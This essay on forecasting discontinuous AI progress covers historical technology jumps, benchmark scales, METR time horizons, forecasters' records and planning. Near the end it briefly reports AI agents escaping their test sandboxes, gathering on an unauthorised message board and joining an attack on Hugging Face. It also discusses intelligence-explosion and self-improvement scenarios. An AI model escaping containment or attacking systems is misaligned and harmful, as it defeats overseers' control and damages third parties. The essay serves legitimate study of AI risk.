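A new regime often leads to faster progress without an immediate jump. Grace notes that the first jet-powered cars to beat piston-engine cars were not much faster, although jet-powered cars could ultimately go much faster. The land speed record then began to rise by 164 miles an hour each year, up from 1.8. The first laser did not make a bright enough spot to photograph for publication, but over the next 15 years the highest intensity of artificial light doubled about every six months, compared with every ten years before.

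In 1986 physicists found a ceramic that superconducts at around 30 kelvins. AI Impacts measured this as a jump of 26 years, but Grace did not consider it clearly outside the earlier trend. The 140-year jump came in 1987 with a related ceramic. A forecaster who saw the new class of material in 1986 would have had good reason to expect another surprise.

The evidence that technologies with fewer parts are more likely to jump is weaker. Grace would intuitively expect the energy density of fuels to jump more than the speed of cars, which depends on many parts. But the eight trends related to basic physics were not especially jumpy. How the parts combine may matter more than how many there are. If ten parts each contribute a tenth of the value, the value grows gradually as they are finished, but if all ten are necessary, it arrives all at once with the last. Transatlantic flight was closer to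 the second case, since speed was useless without enough range to cross.

Earlier effort is also hard to measure. Physicists had studied superconductors for 75 years before the ceramics appeared, but few had looked at oxides. Mathematicians had worked on the matrix multiplication exponent for more than half a century before its thousand-year jump in 2026. So earlier effort makes a jump less likely only if people searched in the right places, and nobody knows in advance where those are.

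Quick deployment matters more for how much a jump changes the world than for whether record performance jumps. According to AI Impacts, the United States had built only about nine atomic bombs by the end of its 1946 tests. Together they had the power of about 180,000 tons of TNT, while the Allies had dropped more than two million tons of bombs on Europe during the war. Explosive power per kilogram had jumped, but nuclear arsenals took years to grow large enough to destroy whole countries.

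### Technologies that met the criteria and did not jump

Fusion power meets three of the six criteria for likelihood. It has enormous headroom, since a kilogram of its usual fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, can release about four times as much energy as a kilogram of uranium. It is a new regime for power stations, and a reactor is worthless to an electricity company if it uses more energy than it produces. But after about seventy years of research, no power station runs on fusion. In December 2022 a laboratory in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. The same reaction had already made bombs far more powerful in the 1950s, so new physics can cause a jump in one use without causing one in another.

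Molecular manufacturing meets even more of these criteria. In 1986, Eric Drexler popularised the idea of tiny machines that would build products by placing molecules exactly where they are needed. The headroom is large, few people have worked on it, and machines that copy themselves could spread very quickly. A machine that places most molecules wrongly might produce nothing useful. Living cells show that something similar is possible, since they build proteins from instructions in their genes. Yet there was no jump in the four decades after 1986.

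The table gives rough judgements, several of which are open to argument.

| Technology | Large headroom | New regime | Few parts | No weaker version that pays | Little earlier effort | Quick deployment | Large jump at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Steam engine | yes | yes | partly | no | yes | no | no |
| Aeroplane | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
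| Laser | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Fusion power | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Molecular manufacturing | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | not so far |

Counting how many criteria a technology meets does not work, because the laser and molecular manufacturing each meet five, more than nuclear weapons do. Headroom and a new regime can't separate these cases, because every technology in the table has both. One difference is that experiments had shown that a chain reaction was possible before the United States spent most of the money on the bomb, while nobody has shown that the crucial steps in molecular manufacturing will work. A demonstrated mechanism may therefore be the most useful criterion, but like the others, it comes from looking at cases with known outcomes.

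### Applying the criteria to AI

AI clearly has a lot of room to improve, and better software can spread quickly over existing chips, so a useful jump is more likely on those criteria. It is less likely on the criterion of earlier effort, because companies already spend enormous sums on AI, although they could all be neglecting the same idea. Weaker versions also already earn a lot of money, which favors gradual progress. AI Impacts adds that if an ideal AI would be much smarter than a person, then human intelligence is evidence that lesser general intelligences can work. The number of missing parts is unknown.

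The main dispute is over whether general AI would be a new regime or present AI scaled up. Bensinger defines general AI by comparison with people, whose brains can do biochemistry and particle physics although nothing in their evolutionary past required it. Yudkowsky groups natural selection, humans and general AI together, apart from today's systems. Christiano asked why the group excludes *Homo erectus* and modern AI, since he saw only differences of degree. He thought that after a few years of engineering work, even GPT-3 could improve itself if its computers never broke down, but that this might take billions of years and people would improve it much sooner.

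Shah compared reaching human level to building the first bridge longer than ten metres. The threshold matters economically, but he saw no reason for the technology to behave differently there. He thought a new regime was especially unlikely if general AI came soon, presumably because there would be less time to find one.

In 2021 Bensinger discussed a scenario in which a niche method produces general AI in 2026 and GPT-3 turns out to have been on a very different path. This hasn't happened. The systems that now solve research-level mathematics are large language models like GPT-3, with long reasoning and much more training. Their abilities also extend to several of the sciences that Bensinger used to define general AI, which is considerable evidence for Christiano and Shah's views. Even if long reasoning counts as a new regime, it has already arrived, and it sped up progress on broad measures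 without causing a large break.

The best evidence for the other side may be how little data people need. A person learns to reason well after hearing a few hundred million words, while a language model may train on 15 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as many. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because people also learn from sight and touch and start with a brain shaped by evolution. Still, it suggests that a much more efficient way of learning exists. AI researchers may be in a similar position to physicists between 1903 and 1938, who knew that atoms held a vast store of energy but had no way to release it.

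*Discontinuous paths* argues that brain emulation, or running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer, could also cause an abrupt jump because people would be "stealing" a finished design. The essay compares this to stealing nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation keeps locked up nearby. Lock-picking tools could improve gradually for years without producing any nanotechnology, until one more improvement opened the door. The comparison works best if a partly accurate emulation is useless. If such an emulation can already do some paid work, Christiano's argument applies again.

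Abrupt consequences may not require a new regime. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers "Probably" and compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which also passes smoothly through its critical threshold. This claim is about self-improvement, and evidence that AI is only scaling up does not refute it.

### Shah's estimate in numbers

Shah's 5% comes from a hypothetical reference class in which one technology in twenty had a sudden large impact. Bayes' rule shows how far evidence of a new regime should move it. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Suppose the evidence is five times as likely if a jump is coming as it is otherwise. The odds become 5 to 19, and the probability is

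5 / (5 + 19) = 20.8%,

or about 21%. The factor of five is an assumption, not a measurement, and the result depends heavily on it:

| How many times likelier the evidence is if a jump is coming | Probability of a jump |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 9.5% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 19 | 50% |

Past jumps give a rough estimate of the factor. Of the ten events behind AI Impacts' large robust jumps, about five used a physical principle new to the task: nuclear weapons, the ceramic superconductor, the first Atlantic cable, the 1919 flight and the intercontinental missile. If half of all jumps involve a new regime, the factor is five only if 10% of technologies that don't jump also involve one. If 25% do, the factor is two and the probability rises only to 9.5%. Steam engines, jet cars and lasers suggest that new regimes without an immediate jump are fairly common, so five is probably too high.

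It also isn't certain that general AI would be a new regime. With the same 50% and 10%, learning that it is not one would lower the probability from 5% to 2.8%. Someone who gives a new regime a 30% chance should therefore estimate the probability at 0.3 × 20.8% + 0.7 × 2.8%, or about 8%.

Multiplying the factors for several criteria is valid only if the criteria are independent, and they often are not. The effect on the estimate can be large, since two factors of five make 25, which raises the probability from 5% to 57%. New regimes, for example, usually come with large headroom. Grace also points out that if a weapon works only on a large scale, nobody has much reason to spend small sums on it every year, so a lack of weaker versions can explain a lack of earlier effort, and counting both would mostly count the same fact twice.

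### Hindsight and a fair test

Many of the jumps on a short list will share features, whether or not those features matter. Grace includes "When Isambard Kingdom Brunel is somehow involved" among the circumstances in which jumps seem common. Brunel designed the *Great Eastern*, which then laid the second Atlantic cable, so he is connected to two of the ten events. Nobody would use this to forecast AI, but a feature that seems more plausible could have equally little predictive value.

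Suppose a researcher checks ten jumps for 20 features that have nothing to do with jumps, each present in half of all technologies. Any given feature has only a 5.5% chance of appearing in at least eight of the ten jumps. But if the features are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 appears that often is about two in three, and the researcher could easily mistake such a feature for a cause.

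A fair test would have four parts:

1. Researchers write down the criteria precisely enough that two people who apply them separately usually agree.
2. They choose technologies by a rule that has nothing to do with jumps, as Sempere did with Wikipedia's list.
3. Raters judge each technology using only documents written before a fixed date. Obscure technologies are best, because everyone knows how nuclear weapons turned out.
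4. Other people, who have not seen the ratings, decide which technologies jumped within a stated period after that date.

A forecast needs a stated period, because otherwise a technology that fails to jump can always count as one that hasn't jumped yet. For example, AI Impacts suggests that energy storage might also jump "at some far future time", since nuclear fuel holds so much more energy than chemical fuel. The reasoning is sound, but no observation in the next few decades could count against the forecast.

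The test would also need many cases. Suppose 8% of technologies jump, and a criterion is met by half of those and a tenth of the rest. Among 500 technologies, 66 would meet the criterion, and 20 of those would jump. That is 30%, nearly four times the base rate. With only 50 technologies, about seven would meet it and two of those would jump, a result that a criterion with no predictive value could match by luck.

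## Forecasting a jump and detecting one early

A forecaster can apply the criteria to a technology before it has any track record. AI has several years of measurements, which could help either to predict a jump before it starts or to recognise one soon after. Recognising a jump is easier than predicting it, but leaves less time to respond. Fermi could predict when his pile would become critical because he knew from theory which quantity would reach zero at that point, but nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

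### One scale for models and tests

Detecting a jump requires a measure on which scores can keep rising, whereas scores on most tests reach a ceiling within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 tests into one long scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

The method gives each model a capability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

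1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard. The fitting has four steps:

1. Collect scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models, and left out any model with results on three or fewer tests.
2. Start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1.
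3. Adjust all the numbers together until the squared differences between predicted and actual scores are as small as possible, with a small penalty for extreme values.
4. Fix the zero point and the unit, since adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an early language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took. The method does not use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

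On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, and 3% and 65% on a hypothetical test with difficulty 2.5 and slope 4. The same gain in capability looks modest on one test and like a jump on the other, so a break in the combined scale is much better evidence of a jump in capability than a leap on a single test. But one number can't show how a model's skills differ. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that involved images. A jump in only one skill would barely move the scale.

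### How quickly a break would show

Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. The simulated capabilities rose in a straight line until 2027 and then twice as fast, while new tests became harder at a steady rate. They generated noisy scores, fitted the scale to them, and then fitted a line with one bend to the leading models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it exceeded a set threshold.

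Detecting an acceleration took about three months. Noise in the scores had the largest effect on this time. Raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, so a speed-up at a single company would be harder to notice. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

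Time horizons that double every 3.6 months grow 1.8-fold in three months. If the pace doubled and no one noticed for three months, they would grow 3.2-fold in that time.

The method also raises many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration at all, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress really has doubled in pace, and the method never misses a doubling. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

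0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38) = 23%.

Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using an alarm only as a reason to look for other evidence.

When applied to real scores, the method dated the acceleration to April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and by 0.69 units a year after it. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just below the threshold of 2. METR had found a similar change in time horizons, which went from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. This agreement makes a false alarm less likely, although both measures cover many of the same models.

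A discontinuity is different from a bend in the trend line. People would notice a single model far above the trend as soon as they tested it, but they would need several more models to tell a real jump from a lucky or badly run test.

### What the measures show in late 2026

Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicts METR's time horizons fairly well. The horizon in minutes is about e^(3.69*C* − 4.58), where *C* is the capability score. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. If that rate continued after GPT-5's release in August 2025, the leading models would have been at about 3.34 in November 2026. The formula then gives a time horizon of 38 hours, or 24 to 66 hours across the confidence interval for the rate.

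METR's measured time horizon for November 2026 is about 40 hours, or one work week. So time horizons have grown roughly seventeenfold since GPT-5 while staying on the trend visible in 2025. If the pace had doubled in October 2025, as METR estimates it did at Anthropic, the same formula would give about 340 hours.

The difference has several possible causes. Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models in November, while the Anthropic estimate includes unreleased ones. The formula may no longer hold so far beyond the data it is based on. Very long horizons are also hard to measure. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long they would take a person.

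The estimated growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the estimate of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis but included the uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error shifts all the models' horizons together, so it hardly affects the growth rate.

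The time-horizon measure can still show a jump when a model's ability improves steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A steadily improving model's time horizon would therefore rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes. Today's leading models are far beyond that range, so this effect can't explain the recent growth in their time horizons.

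No company has pulled far ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The clearest sign of a break is in Anthropic's own version of the index, but people interpret that chart differently. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it and found that a jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this fit includes both a jump and a steeper slope. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, an essay in Gary Marcus's newsletter, counters that Mythos was not far off trend on the broader Epoch index, and that much of the recent advance probably came from tools such as code interpreters.

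The public measures therefore show a faster trend since 2024 and no clear discontinuity. Progress may have accelerated again since late 2025, but most of the evidence is private.

### Three curves through the same points

Predicting a jump means extending a curve, and several curves usually fit the data. A logistic curve, the simplest S-curve, begins almost exactly like an exponential. At 10% of its ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential it started on, and at 50% it is 50% below. With errors as large as those for Opus 4.6, nobody could detect the ceiling until models were about halfway to it.

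The table shows three imaginary curves for the time horizon, in hours. All three pass through 40 hours in November 2026, growing at roughly the same rate.

| Curve | Nov 2025 | Nov 2026 | Nov 2027 | Nov 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve with a ceiling of 400 hours | 3.4 | 40 | 240 | 380 |
| Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | 4.0 | 40 | 400 | 4,100 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 6.0 | 40 | 580 | 55,000 |

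METR estimated a time horizon of about five hours for the best model of November 2025, which doesn't rule out any of the curves. Their predictions for November 2028 range from about ten weeks of work to 27 years. The last curve reaches infinity a year later, but Ord showed that no limited stretch of data can establish that this will happen.

Faster-than-exponential growth is more plausible for time horizons than for most measures, because an AI system that could do tasks of any length as reliably as a person would have an infinite horizon even if its ability was finite. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say people strongly disagree about how much of this growth to expect, and that different assumptions about it can lead to vastly different predictions. They also doubt that any finite horizon marks the point where AI can replace a company's programmers.

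In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported levelling off about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives small and large values equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable.

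A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted midpoint with a horizon of about 2.3 hours, so the fitted curve should level off below about five hours. The leading models now have horizons roughly eight times that long.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which the time horizon depends on the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. They proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then by shrinking percentages, and finally levels off. Their fit put the midpoint of the basic model curve in November 2024 and the midpoint of the reasoning curve in June 2026. Growth should therefore have begun to slow by now, but METR's November figures show no sign of this.

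They wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they said new breakthroughs could keep growth exponential. This makes the general idea hard to test, because its supporters can attribute any further growth to a new S-curve. The idea is still a fair warning that the trend may depend on new methods arriving in time. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Growth is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown hasn't come yet.

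### An audit of the evidence

Forecasters often relate time horizons to the computing power used in training, because they can estimate how fast computing power will grow. In August, Costa (2026) checked how much public data was available for this in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. Of 62 selected AI systems, only seven had both a METR time horizon and an estimate of training compute. METR's horizons covered only closed models, and 19 of the 27 closed models had no compute estimate, including all of those from 2026. The data are also unlikely to be missing at random, because the companies decide what to disclose.

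The evidence is also not very independent, because 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit came from METR's time horizon programme. If METR's tasks have a hidden bias, it may affect all 52.

Changing the test can also make progress appear to accelerate. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both its old and new task sets. When the horizon doubled on the old set, it increased 2.3-fold on the new one. A seven-month doubling time would therefore become 5.8 months with no change in the models. With so few models, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 to 31 models measured on both sets.

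Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, partly because METR's new version showed a faster trend than the old one. Their other reasons included new models that continued the fast trend.

Costa recommends that a forecaster state the exact test and version, how the model was run, which data connect the variables, and how well the method predicted past results. The audit does not conclude that forecasting is impossible. One researcher chose the sample, but the gaps found are large enough that a different sample would probably show them too.

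### Benchmarks and work inside companies

A forecast can be right about a benchmark and wrong about real work. METR (2026) warned in January that time horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee was about two minutes. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

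Later that month, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts with data OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. Naam used a stricter time horizon, based on 80% reliability. Horizons estimated from Epoch's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for comparable models, and 41 times as long as Google's. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, was more than 100 times too high. An estimate for the best models in September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which works out to about 12 minutes.

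This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a time horizon as the length of job AI can take over. But a constant gap would only delay the predicted date. A factor of 133 would delay it by about seven doublings, or 25 months at the current pace. Naam goes further and argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months is too short a period to tell whether this will last.

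The 80% standard also makes the gap look larger than a 50% standard would. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably a few hours, perhaps a tenth to a twentieth of METR's figure of a work week. Some real tasks may be impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing information. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Critics raised this problem with Naam and also suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of the companies whose data he used. Outsiders can't check whether it is, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures.

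### How forecasters have done

Most forecasts of the past two years underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

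In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative, and the November figure is already around 40 hours. She had given a result that high about a one in five chance, so the miss was not a bad one, but her prediction was too low, as such predictions usually are.

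Some forecasters have done well. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo deserves more attention for this, though people are much more likely to look back at an old forecast if it came true.

These records mostly concern progress along a fast trend. They show that forecasters tended to underestimate its rate, but provide little evidence about whether anyone can predict a discontinuity. A forecaster who always extended the latest exponential would have beaten most experts since 2024 without ever predicting a jump.

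### The November revisions

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*. In April he moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier. METR's findings at Anthropic then surprised the group. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI alone would speed up progress 1.7-fold by November, the speedup that METR's figures imply.

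They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their methods give different dates for the AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
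| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of their own productivity | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

The agreement is limited evidence because several of the methods rely on evidence from the same company. The last method also depends heavily on METR's estimate. If a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, either the model or the observation may be wrong. METR would not be surprised if overall progress had sped up by as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times. Lifland and colleagues say they could not reach strong conclusions about why their model had failed.

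Not everyone changed their forecast as much. Mowshowitz gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and notes that small changes in acceleration change the date dramatically. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%.

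Paul Christiano's forecast is perhaps the most striking, because he was the main defender of gradualism in the 2021 discussions. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a November interview, he gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He expects the automation of AI research to rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of research labour, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). His forecast is still gradualist, because it doesn't depend on discovering a missing insight, and AI would already matter a great deal before superintelligence arrived. But the progress he forecasts is very fast, and he sees very little chance that the transition will look smooth.

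### Leading indicators

A leading indicator changes before ability does, or at least before outsiders can measure the change in ability. Three such indicators are often suggested for AI, and they work much better for jumps caused by self-improvement than for other kinds.

| Indicator | Self-improvement | A new method | An ability that appears abruptly in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation time | Falls as AI takes over research | No reliable warning | No reliable warning |
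| Share of AI research done by AI | Rises towards 100% | No direct warning, though more research may find the method sooner | No direct warning |
| Gap between internal and released models | Widens as progress speeds up | Widens abruptly once a company uses the method | Widens abruptly once an internal model gains the ability |

Ord proposes that companies report their generation time. A falling generation time would be an early sign of the phase in which growth is faster than exponential. But a company could also halve its generation time by splitting each round in two. A gain of 10% every month is the same as 21% every two months, so the generation time means little without the gain per round. Companies would also have to say which kind of improvement they are counting.

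The share of research done by AI has a different problem, which is that equal increases in it don't speed up research equally. With the strict bottleneck that Kwa examined, automating half the work can at most double the pace, while automating 90% can raise it at most tenfold, and 99% a hundredfold. The last few percentage points therefore matter most, and they are also the hardest to measure. The share can also rise without any speed-up if AI does extra work that nobody would otherwise have done.

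Even an accurate share would describe only part of the loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings convinced Davidson that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought. He changed his mind less about the second stage, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. He therefore moved strongly towards expecting full automation soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards.

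Anthropic's warning threshold is based on how the pace of progress compares with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but she thinks it already has. METR's analyses gave speed-ups both well below and well above a factor of 2, so informed people could disagree for months about whether a company had crossed the threshold.

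The gap between internal and released models is the only one of the three that could reveal a new method before the public sees it. On METR's chart, two unreleased Anthropic models had the same dates as public models and scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay calculated that this equals only about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. The size of the gap depends on the pace of progress as well as the release delay. If a company always holds models for three months before release, the gap is about 7 points at 29 points a year and 14 at twice that rate.

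The gap can also widen without a jump, because a company may hold back a model that is expensive to run, needs more safety testing, or would help competitors. To tell whether a jump widened the gap, outsiders would need dated scores for the internal models and the reasons for the delay. They currently get this information only when a company chooses to share it.

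## Whether planning requires knowing the mechanism

People outside an AI company may not learn what caused a jump until well after it has happened. A government might therefore have to prepare without knowing whether to expect self-improvement, a new method or something else. It can still prepare for some of the effects, just as a hospital can buy a backup generator without knowing why the power will fail, but to prevent a jump it would need to know the likely cause.

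### Insuring against unknown causes

A house insurer needs to know how likely a fire is and how much damage it would do, but not whether it will start in the kitchen or the fuse box. Similarly, in 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X", an illness from some still unknown pathogen, to its list of research priorities. Hospitals can stockpile masks and train staff for Disease X now, but nobody can make a vaccine against it until someone identifies the pathogen.

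Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the policy research organisation RAND apply this reasoning to AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for plausible scenarios that would matter a great deal and have had too little preparation. Sarma and colleagues recommend doing the same for AI, and deciding in advance which events should make planners reconsider. They suggest two: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first would be informative whatever had produced the ability, but choosing the second already assumes that self-improvement is the thing to watch.

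*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) similarly advises universities and other research institutions to decide now what they will do if, for example, AI reviewers become as reliable as human experts. Institutions take years to change, but models change within months, so a safeguard designed around today's models would arrive after newer models had replaced them. This is a good reason to plan around abilities, which matter however developers achieve them.

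The probability of a sudden jump can be estimated without knowing what would cause it. AI Impacts first estimates it from the history of technology, without using any particular knowledge of AI, and then asks whether any feature of AI should change the estimate.

The comparison with insurance has two weaknesses. Insurers can estimate fire risk using records from millions of houses, while the record of technological jumps covers only a few dozen cases. Insurance also pays out after the loss, and no payment could make up for the worst outcomes people fear from AI, so planners have to prevent or limit the harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the choices of developers and governments change the risk, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, planners need to know which choices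 change the risk. Sarma and colleagues note that a decision-maker who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would change that chance.

### What Szilard could and could not plan

From September 1933 Leo Szilard knew in outline how a nuclear chain reaction could work, but not which element would sustain one. He first favoured beryllium and later indium, but neither works.

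He could still do a few things. He applied for a patent in 1934 and, after the War Office showed no interest, assigned it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. He tried to raise money to test the elements systematically but did not get enough. By December 1938 he had given up on the idea, and he wrote to the Admiralty that it no longer needed to maintain the patent. When he heard about fission in January, he hurriedly withdrew the letter.

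Once Szilard knew that the element he needed for a chain reaction was uranium, he could plan much more specifically. In 1939 he helped write Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, which urged the government to secure a supply of uranium ore. He also looked for graphite pure enough to slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. None of this would have made sense in 1934, when he didn't yet know which element to use and might have spent money on beryllium.

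Secrecy shows the difference best. Szilard's secret patent probably achieved little, because physicists in several countries thought of a chain reaction within weeks of hearing about fission. But in 1940 he persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing how few neutrons pure graphite absorbs. German physicists relied on their own less favourable measurement and turned to heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the German project, but withholding one crucial number was clearly a more targeted precaution than hiding the general idea.

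Szilard's early steps were also cheap, which matters because most speculative ideas fail, and people remember him because he turned out to be right. Keeping every such idea secret would have cost a government little, even though most of the secrets would have been worthless, but buying the materials for every idea would have wasted a lot of money.

### Whether the explosion debate is the wrong frame

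In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he encounters in San Francisco is about recursive self-improvement. People argue over whether it is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. Smith increasingly doubts that this is the right way to frame AI safety.

The debate he summarises is far from settled. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. Waiting for the two sides to agree might delay a safety plan for a long time.

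Serious harm also doesn't require an intelligence explosion. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its internal cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environments and reached the internet. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Better isolation and a faster way to shut the agents down would have helped, whatever one believes about self-improvement.

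The debate over an intelligence explosion is a poor way to decide whether to secure computers, report incidents or train inspectors, but it is the right way to approach some other decisions. If progress is about to accelerate sharply, a regulator who plans to write rules after seeing the next three models may not have time to write them. Whether and when to slow research also depends on what that research is likely to produce.

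### Measures that fit one mechanism

Different mechanisms would give warning in different places and to different people:

| Mechanism | What to watch | Who could act | Likely warning | What would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement loop | Pace of research inside the leading companies | Those companies, and inspectors with access to them | Probably months | Checks that begin only at public release |
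| New method found anywhere | Unexplained leads on many tests at once | Whoever finds it, then governments | Little or none | Watching only the largest companies |
| Overhang | Who owns the chips, and how many copies they could run | Chip owners and cloud companies | Perhaps days between the first system and many copies | Limits on new training runs or new chips |
| Ability crossing a threshold | Rare early successes across many small training runs | The company training the model | Some, if anyone notices those successes | Extending the average score of earlier models |

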